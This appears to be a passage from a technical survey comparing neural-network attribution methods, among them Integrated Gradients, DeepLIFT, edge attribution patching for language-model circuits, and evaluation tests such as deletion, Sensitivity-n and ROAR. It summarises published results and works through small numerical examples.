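In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to giving every baseline the same weight. They used six baselines: black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the image's corners, and two samples of noise. For each baseline, they computed a map and estimated how many of its top-ranked pixels they had to mask to halve the network's score. They gave more weight to baselines whose maps required masking fewer pixels.

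Across seven networks, the average deletion score improved from 0.0575 with equal weights to 0.0428. The score for the maps' overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects also rose, from 0.407 to 0.455. Each image took about 5.7 times as long to process. The better deletion score is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because the weights themselves come from a small deletion test. The overlap score avoids that circularity but, like hand-drawn boxes, it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

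*FRInGe* replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability. It starts from the actual image, changes the pixels step by step to move the network's prediction towards that even distribution, and integrates the gradient along the way. The user no longer has to decide what a missing pixel looks like, but the final image still depends on settings such as the step size and the amount of smoothing.

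Its clearest gain was on a measure called Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the network's confidence. On the insertion version of that measure, it beat all ten existing methods on five of six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. Its ordinary insertion score on that network was 0.492, below the 0.563 of Blur Integrated Gradients, so which method is best still depends on the measure.

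### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the actual input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In the formal version, the user sees one feature's attribution and must decide between two possible model behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases over an interval around its actual value.

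The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline, or at least part of a distribution of baselines, lies outside the interval.
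- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Let specificity be the probability that the user recognises the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

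specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

Three models with one feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Model | Output for x below 1 | Output from x = 1 upwards | Integrated Gradients | Raw gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2x | 3 − x | 1 | −1 |
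| C | 3 − 2.5x | x/2 | −2 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0), so DeepLIFT gives the same numbers as Integrated Gradients. Models A and B both have an attribution of 1, but increasing x slightly raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically near x = 2, yet their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ near the baseline. The raw gradient correctly describes the local behaviour of all three models.

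Setting x back to 0 instead favors Integrated Gradients. The output falls by 1 in models A and B and rises by 2 in model C, exactly matching the attributions, while the raw gradient has the wrong sign for B and C. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect Integrated Gradients to score poorly on deletion tests, which usually make large changes. It is a reason not to treat a positive attribution as grounds for increasing a feature.

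The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which Integrated Gradients satisfies, don't make its attributions informative about nearby inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A worst-case result does not show how often the problem arises. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 had opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify the direction of the effect when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range, and which features had unusually large effects.

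Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The baseline again affected Integrated Gradients, which generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the raw gradient perfectly detects whether a feature matters within a small enough interval. As printed, the proposition uses the same interval for every model. This is too strong, because a model can be flat at the input and steep just beside it, but the claim holds if the interval can depend on the model. They acknowledge that the gradient can fail over moderately larger changes.

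Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who can define their question precisely run the model on altered inputs instead of relying on an attribution. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the question is whether changing them by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs give at least a 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms.

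### Choosing a baseline for the question

Defenders of baseline-referenced methods reply that an explicit baseline is an advantage, because the user can choose it to fit the question. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare attribution to measuring a car's speed, which is meaningless without a reference point. They allow any baseline, provided the user reads the attributions as explaining the difference between two outputs.

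They also note that Gradient × Input is Integrated Gradients computed in a single step with an implicit baseline of zero. They reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues that the output at the baseline should be close to zero. Their example is DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and still outputs boxes when the image is entirely black. With that black image as the baseline, the attributions explain how the boxes for a photograph differ from the boxes for the black image.

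The blood sugar example supports this reply. With a healthy level as the baseline, the attributions explain why the model predicts a higher risk for this patient than for a healthy one, and a level of 0 can correctly get a large attribution. The raw gradient describes only the effect of a small change in the level, which may be zero if the predicted risk has already plateaued. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on an answer to "Compared to what?", and they want researchers to report the answer they used.

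Images rarely offer such a natural alternative. Black, average and blurred baselines are all defensible, and the Integrated Gradients score on ResNet18 ranged from 0.156 to 0.304 across them. A researcher who tries all three and reports the best gives Integrated Gradients three attempts and the raw gradient only one, so a fair comparison has to fix the baseline before scoring.

Cui and Fan would replace deletion tests with a check on how closely the attributions add up to the change in output. This check can't select a baseline either, because Integrated Gradients passes it with any baseline, including a black one that gives black pixels zero attribution.

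## Does averaging gradients help beyond multiplying by the displacement?

If using a baseline helps by correcting the gradient, it should improve attributions even when the displacement stays the same. A comparison with raw gradients can't test this because raw gradients leave out the displacement. Testing it requires comparing methods that multiply the same displacement by different slopes, such as Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.

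In a network with a single ReLU, averaging gradients scales every attribution by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Averaging should therefore matter most when slopes change a lot between the baseline and the input, and by different factors for different features, as when one feature has saturated and another has not.

### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, then used each attribution method to choose which pixels to erase so that an 8 would become a 3 or a 6. For every pixel, they subtracted the attribution for the target digit from the attribution for the original digit. They erased the pixels with positive differences, largest first, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They scored each method by the change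 in the log-odds between the two digits, measured on 1,000 images for each conversion.

Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient × Input on MNIST. Using 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference, so the result probably wasn't due to a coarse approximation of the integral. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and sudden jumps in the gradient are uncommon on this dataset. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did best, and switching layers to the Rescale rule made it worse. Since Rescale also averages slopes, the gain came from how RevealCancel handles positive and negative influences that cancel.

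Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation did poorly because it discards negative signals, which help to tell one digit from another. The missing displacement may also have hurt it, since they seem to have multiplied it by the displacement only in their DNA experiment. Without that factor, a black background pixel can rank highly even though erasing it changes nothing.

### Binding sites in simulated DNA

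In their second experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues gave every method the same displacement. The proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to DNA at short patterns of letters called motifs. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif at random positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. They trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1.

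The network received four numbers for each position, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. The baseline was the background frequency of each letter, which was 0.3 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.3 for T. The displacements for an A were therefore 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation by these displacements, so those methods differed from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT only in the slopes.

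For each test sequence, they found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attributions within each stretch. A TAL1 match should get a high total for the TAL1 task and a low one for the GATA1 task. Its total should also rise with the strength of the match, which they measured as the log-odds that the stretch came from the motif rather than the background.

The totals from Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation jumped suddenly at a match strength of about 7 and hardly increased above it. Both methods could give a high score to a weak chance match, such as CAGTTG where the real motif has CAGATG. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the jump to the thresholding artefact, in which the gradient changes abruptly when a ReLU switches on. The totals from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually, so a better slope did help here.

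Guided Backpropagation also produced false positives, giving TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 task. Multiplying by the displacement did not correct this.

Integrated Gradients had a different weakness on the task of detecting both motifs. It sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total attribution of zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs and the right answer depended on each. Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule had the same problem, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed it. The task resembles the function min(a, b), where averaging gradients along a straight line can give all the credit to one feature.

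This experiment has an advantage over deletion tests because the researchers knew which letters determined the right answer. It still measures the network's reasoning indirectly, since a network could classify the sequences well without using every inserted motif.

### Scoring connections inside a language model

Researchers have since made the same comparison on the connections inside language models. They want to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The network's components are usually attention heads, which move information between word positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 Small, an early and often-studied language model, has 32,491 edges.

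Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, explain the standard approach, activation patching, with two prompts. The model should predict a plural verb such as "are" after the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" after the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". To test an edge, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives that edge the activation it has on the corrupted one. The change in the output measures the edge's importance. Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge.

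Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from part u to part v, it computes

EAP(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(clean)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss that rises as the model does worse, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v. The formula applies Gradient × Input to an edge, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

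Hanna and colleagues kept the activation difference and replaced the single gradient with an average, in a variant called EAP-IG. It blends the word embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradients over the blends:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, EAP-IG is plain EAP. The completeness of Integrated Gradients doesn't carry over to EAP-IG, because the proof requires the gradient and the displacement to refer to the same quantity as it moves along a line. EAP-IG moves the word embeddings in a straight line but multiplies the gradients by a difference between internal activations.

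### An objective with no gradient at the clean prompt

Averaging is essential when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those on the clean prompt. Researchers can use it for any task because they don't have to specify a right and a wrong answer. But the divergence is never negative and is zero at the clean prompt, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. Plain EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero.

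Suppose a model chooses only between "are" and "is", and let z be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If z is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the slope of the divergence at any z is the current probability of "are" minus its probability on the clean prompt:

| z | Probability of "are" | Slope of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean) | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
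| 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.48 |
| −1.2 | 0.23 | −0.65 |
| −2 (corrupted) | 0.12 | −0.76 |

Moving z from 2 to −2 raises the divergence from 0 to 1.52. The gradient at the clean prompt is 0, so it predicts a change of −4 × 0 = 0. Averaging the gradient over five steps (the first five rows) gives a slope of −0.30 and a predicted change of 1.22.

This zero occurs because the loss has its minimum at the clean prompt by construction, not because of saturation. It occurs even if every part of the network responds strongly to small changes. A researcher can avoid the problem by using another loss, such as the difference between two logits. A fair test of averaging therefore has to compare EAP and EAP-IG using the same loss, one that suits both methods.

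### Circuit faithfulness with and without averaging

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 Small with six tasks. They built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, gave every other edge its activation from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model on the clean prompt, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt. Both attribution methods also use the corrupted prompt's activations as their baseline.

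| Task | Example | EAP compared with EAP-IG, using the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the recipient (Mary) after a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk | Both level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Choose "he" or "she" after a profession | Both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater than | Complete "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 for small circuits |
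| Capital to country | Complete "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | Choose a verb to follow "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category | Complete "diamonds, and other" | EAP-IG has a large lead |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. In smaller trials on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, it did better wherever the two methods visibly differed. Both methods used the same activation difference, so these gains are good evidence that averaging gradients can help.

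The reason is less clear. EAP and EAP-IG are both meant to approximate activation patching, so a better slope should bring the estimates closer to the measured effects. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with those effects than EAP's did, but its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the measured ranking than EAP's. It agreed more closely with activation patching only on roughly the top 50 edges.

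A single edge can also account for much of a gain. For subject–verb agreement, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP block, which a circuit needs to work well. Many of the attention heads it selected received no input from the rest of the circuit, so the researchers' clean-up step removed them, and with 100 or 200 edges it removed the whole circuit.

The test may also favour averaging. In circuits of this size, it corrupts about 97% or more of the edges, so the network's activations are far from those on the clean prompt. EAP takes its gradient only at the clean prompt, while EAP-IG includes gradients from partly corrupted inputs, where the activations may be closer to those in the test. This could explain why EAP-IG's circuits sometimes score higher than those from activation patching, which measures each edge's effect while leaving everything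 else clean.

Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the slope somewhere besides the clean prompt, and the details of the integral matter little. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would probably have been enough, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 for images. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer steps are needed because the clean and corrupted activations are closer together than a photograph and a black image. They also tried averaging just two gradients, one at each prompt, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method only on subject–verb agreement. In the example with "are" and "is", the two-gradient average is −0.38 and predicts a rise of 1.52, which is exactly right because the example is symmetrical.

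### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the internals of language models, compared EAP with EAP-IG on four models. The tasks were identifying an indirect object, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC collection. The benchmark measured the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and took the area between the resulting curve and the ideal score of 1, so lower is better. Random rankings scored about 0.7.

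They also ran EAP with a different displacement, measuring each activation from its average value instead of its value on the second prompt. In every case, the test replaced activations with those from the second prompt.

| Task | Model | EAP, displacement from average | EAP, displacement from second prompt | EAP-IG, displacement from second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
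| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
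| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average, but its lead over EAP is small. With the same displacement, EAP-IG scores better in four of the eleven comparisons, EAP scores better in three, and the other four are ties to two decimal places. The mean scores are 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, where lower is better. Without Qwen's result on the indirect-object task, EAP has the better mean, 0.068 against 0.073.

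On this benchmark, matching the displacement to the test matters far more than averaging the gradient, as the second view predicts. EAP's mean score is 0.19 when it measures displacement from average activations and 0.075 when it measures displacement from activations on the second prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the second prompt also supplies the replacement values in the test.

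Another version of EAP-IG blends the internal activations layer by layer instead of the word embeddings. It improved slightly on several tasks but did much worse than EAP on the science questions with Llama, scoring 0.30 on the easy set and 0.37 on the challenge set. It did best on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the chance that a true edge outranked a false one was 0.81, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for the version that blends embeddings.

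### Saturation along the path

Averaging over the whole line includes the part where the output is flat as well as the part where it rises. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much the flat part contributes, using 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. They split the line where the output had made 90% of its rise from the baseline, then computed separate attributions for the two parts.

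The flat stretch can give individual pixels large attributions, even though completeness limits their sum to 10% of the total, because positive and negative attributions cancel. For example, attributions of 50 and −49 add up to 1. When the output is flat, the effects of all the pixels cancel as they move together along the line, but each pixel's gradient need not be zero. This is also why the gradient at a photograph usually looks noisy instead of blank.

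Miglani and colleagues compared the rankings by removing pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, and separately from lowest to highest, then measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better ranking. They used zero as both the baseline and the replacement value for removed pixels.

| Network | Position of the split (0 = baseline, 1 = input) | Size of flat-stretch attributions relative to rising-stretch ones | Area, rising stretch only | Area, flat stretch only | Area, whole line |
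|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

Gradients from the flat stretch dominated the attributions on all three networks but ranked the pixels worst. Gradients from the rising stretch alone ranked them better than gradients from the whole line on every network, and the resulting maps also changed less under small amounts of noise added to the photographs. All three versions multiply by the same displacement, so the differences come only from the gradients.

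This is the clearest support for the first view among the image experiments. Gradients from the region where the output changes rank pixels better than gradients from the saturated region near the input. However, the experiment didn't include Gradient × Input, and the gradients from the saturated region were averaged over at least half of the line, so the gain over a single gradient is still unknown.

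*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise reports that gradients from the flat region are low-quality and proposes concentrating the calculation where the output changes. *IG2* (2024) instead follows a path guided by the network's gradients, which leaves the flat region sooner than a straight line would.

### A path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *EAP-GP*. They found that, for one edge in the indirect-object task, the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line. EAP-GP starts at the clean activations and takes steps that bring the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt as quickly as possible. It averages the gradients along this route and multiplies the average by the usual activation difference. The paper describes the route as ending at the corrupted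 activations, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this because the steps have a fixed length.

They tested the three methods on the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues. With about 2.5% of the edges in the circuit, the mean faithfulness scores over the six tasks were as follows, where 100% matches the full model:

| Model | Edges in the whole model | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
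| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 70.9% | 80.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 231,877 | 79.3% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2,235,025 | 90.9% | 92.8% | 94.4% |

EAP-IG's lead over EAP shrinks from about 10 points on the smallest model to about 2 on the largest. This is partly because 2.5% of a larger model is a much larger circuit, so every method scores close to the maximum. But the lead also shrinks as a share of the gap between EAP and a perfect score, from about a third on GPT-2 Small to about a fifth on GPT-2 XL.

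Averaging also helped much more on some tasks than on others. On GPT-2 Small, it raised the capital-to-country score from 60.5% to 91.6% but the gender-bias score only from 90.1% to 91.0%. EAP sometimes scored higher than EAP-IG at particular circuit sizes. On the greater-than task with GPT-2 Medium, for instance, EAP scored 97.6% and EAP-IG 92.9% when the circuit contained 2.8% of the edges.

EAP-GP's higher scores suggest that some steps along the straight line are wasted, but flat regions may not be the whole explanation. If important edges typically had almost no gradient at either end of the line, averaging the gradients at just the two prompts should fail, but Hanna and colleagues found that it usually worked about as well as EAP-IG. EAP-GP is also slower. On the indirect-object task, it took 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues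 (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits, report a smaller gap, with EAP-GP needing about twice as much computation as EAP-IG, and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

### Narrower gains and different circuits

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared how EAP and EAP-IG rank whole attention heads. For the indirect-object task on GPT-2 Small, it checked the rankings against 26 heads that earlier researchers identified by hand. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with the KL divergence all had an average precision between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with about 0.18 for chance. The choice of gradient made little difference, in line with the earlier finding that EAP and EAP-IG level off at the same faithfulness on this task.

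The same study shows that a method can do well without a displacement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for directions shared by the model's weight gradients across paraphrases of a prompt. Their method needs no corrupted prompt. In a test that replaced the activations of the top-ranked heads, it did about as well as the EAP methods on most of twelve tasks. Ranking by the size of those gradients alone did worse than EAP on all six tasks in the main comparison.

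Averaging may improve consistency more than accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from EAP-IG transferred between groups of inputs much more reliably than circuits from plain EAP.

The choice of slope can also change which parts of a model a researcher finds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which multiplies the same activation difference by a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of an averaged gradient. It tested five models on six tasks, with circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of the parts that appeared in either one, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

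Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. Many of the parts that EAP-IG selects are therefore important for language processing in general, like the edge to the first MLP block that EAP missed in the subject–verb task. Including such parts can raise a circuit's faithfulness score even if we learn little about the task itself from them.

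These results fit the expectation that averaging matters when slopes change unevenly. Averaging made little difference on MNIST, where saturation seems rare, and it helped on DNA, where gradients jumped at a threshold. For language models, it improved some circuits, left others unchanged and made a few worse. But none of these studies tested the expectation directly by measuring how unevenly the slopes changed in each task and checking whether averaging helped more where the changes were more uneven.

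## Does the ranking survive a change of test?

Most of the scores so far come from removing or restoring features in order of attribution. If Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are more faithful in general, they should also beat the raw gradient on other kinds of tests. Changing the replacement value can already reverse the ranking of the methods. Many comparisons also leave out either the raw gradient or Gradient × Input, which limits what they can show about the three views.

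### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Ancona and colleagues developed one such test after Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero, gave different attributions for a handwritten zero. Only Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre of the digit. Removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suspected that occlusion was better at describing single pixels and Integrated Gradients at describing pixels that act together.

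To check this, they asked whether attributions predict the effect of removing a group. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group S of n features,

Σ Rᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

where Rᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. If n is the total number of features, the condition is the same as completeness with a zero baseline, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

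Despite the similar name, the Sensitivity(a) axiom demands much less. It requires only a non-zero attribution for a feature that is the sole difference between the input and the baseline. The saturated network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), with a = b = 1, shows how far apart the two conditions are:

| Method | Attributions of a and b | Removing a: predicted fall, actual fall | Removing both: predicted fall, actual fall |
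|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

All three methods satisfy Sensitivity(a), but none satisfies Sensitivity-n for both group sizes. No attributions could, because those for a and b would each have to be 0 and also sum to 1. One number per feature can't describe how features interact. If features contribute independently, occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, while Gradient × Input generally does so only if the model is also linear.

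Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method came. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of n features, set each group to zero, and correlated the groups' summed attributions with the resulting changes in output. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and repeated this for group sizes up to about 80% of the features. The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), ImageNet photographs and film reviews. They tested occlusion, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not the raw gradient or Guided Backpropagation.

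Occlusion did best on small groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large groups, but DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM. On a very shallow text network, all the methods reached nearly perfect correlations because each word contributed almost independently. On Inception-v3, the largest image network, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong.

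Completeness alone can't produce the good results on large groups, because a correlation depends on how the method divides the total. But the experiment removed features by setting them to zero, which is also the methods' baseline.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, ran a similar test that included the raw gradient. They removed 3,136 pixels at a time, a sixteenth of the image, and correlated the summed attributions with the change in output:

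| Images | Network | Raw gradient | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 0.006 | −0.002 | 0.272 | 0.322 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | −0.007 | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet50 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | −0.016 | −0.053 | −0.016 | −0.050 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.006 | −0.041 | 0.023 | −0.001 |

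DeiT is a vision transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks. On the retinal scans, multiplying the gradient by the displacement did not help by itself, while the two methods that also average slopes did better. This supports the first view, although even a correlation of 0.322 is weak. With EfficientNet, Guided Backpropagation scored higher (0.107) than those two methods, even though it does not average slopes. On ImageNet, no method predicted the changes in output.

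### Retraining the network after removal

As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, an output may fall only because an image with missing pixels looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this by training new networks on the altered images. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
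2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a good ranking puts first takes away information the new network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each setting.

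The network's accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs was 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut this to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images still reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held plenty of information, and most of the drop in the ordinary test, which involves no retraining, came from using a kind of image the network had not been trained on.

The attribution methods did worse than chance. With 90% of the pixels gone, the accuracies were:

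| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Raw gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Raw gradient, squared and averaged over noise | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| Integrated Gradients, squared and averaged over noise | 29.41% | 14.93% | 27.81% |

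The three basic methods were within about five points of one another on each dataset. The raw gradient beat Integrated Gradients on all three datasets at every level of removal, which is the reverse of the usual result. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods never beat the random ranking, but in their own figures Guided Backpropagation is slightly ahead of it when only 10% of the pixels are removed. They did not test DeepLIFT or Gradient × Input.

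### What squaring and noise changed

Squaring the attributions ranks pixels by the magnitude of their attributions, regardless of sign. A signed ranking puts pixels with the most negative attributions last, though they may carry as much information about the class as those with positive attributions. Squaring alone made all three methods slightly better than the random ranking.

The last two rows of the table come from SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the image 15 times, squares each map, and averages the results. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages without squaring and did no better than a single map. Suppose one pixel's attribution alternates between 3 and −3 as the noise changes, while another's is always 1. The ordinary averages are 0 and 1, but the averages of the squares are 9 and 1, so squaring reverses their ranking. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, gave similarly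 large improvements. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, but they did not explain why the gains were so large.

The raw gradient also beat Integrated Gradients in its squared and averaged form. The choice of baseline may have contributed. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline but replaced pixels with the average colour, so Integrated Gradients could have scored lower because it overlooks dark pixels. They did not try a matching baseline.

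### Objections to retraining

ROAR evaluates an attribution for one network by training another. Suppose features A and B are always equal and the original network uses only A. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to A, but if a tester removes A and retrains, the new network can use B and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They remove increasing fractions of the features and expect accuracy to drop once every copy is gone.

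Their demonstration on artificial data also raises a doubt. It uses 16 features, all affected by a shared source of noise, and only four of them depend on the label. They removed the other 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but accuracy with retraining held up until all 12 were gone. They present the early fall as an error of the ordinary test. However, a least-squares model generally gives those 12 features non-zero weights to estimate and subtract the shared noise, so removing them does harm the original model. Faithfulness concerns what the model uses, but in this case ROAR measures what information the data contain.

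*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the gap has the outline of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. A random ranking leaves no such outline, which may partly explain why it did so well in ROAR.

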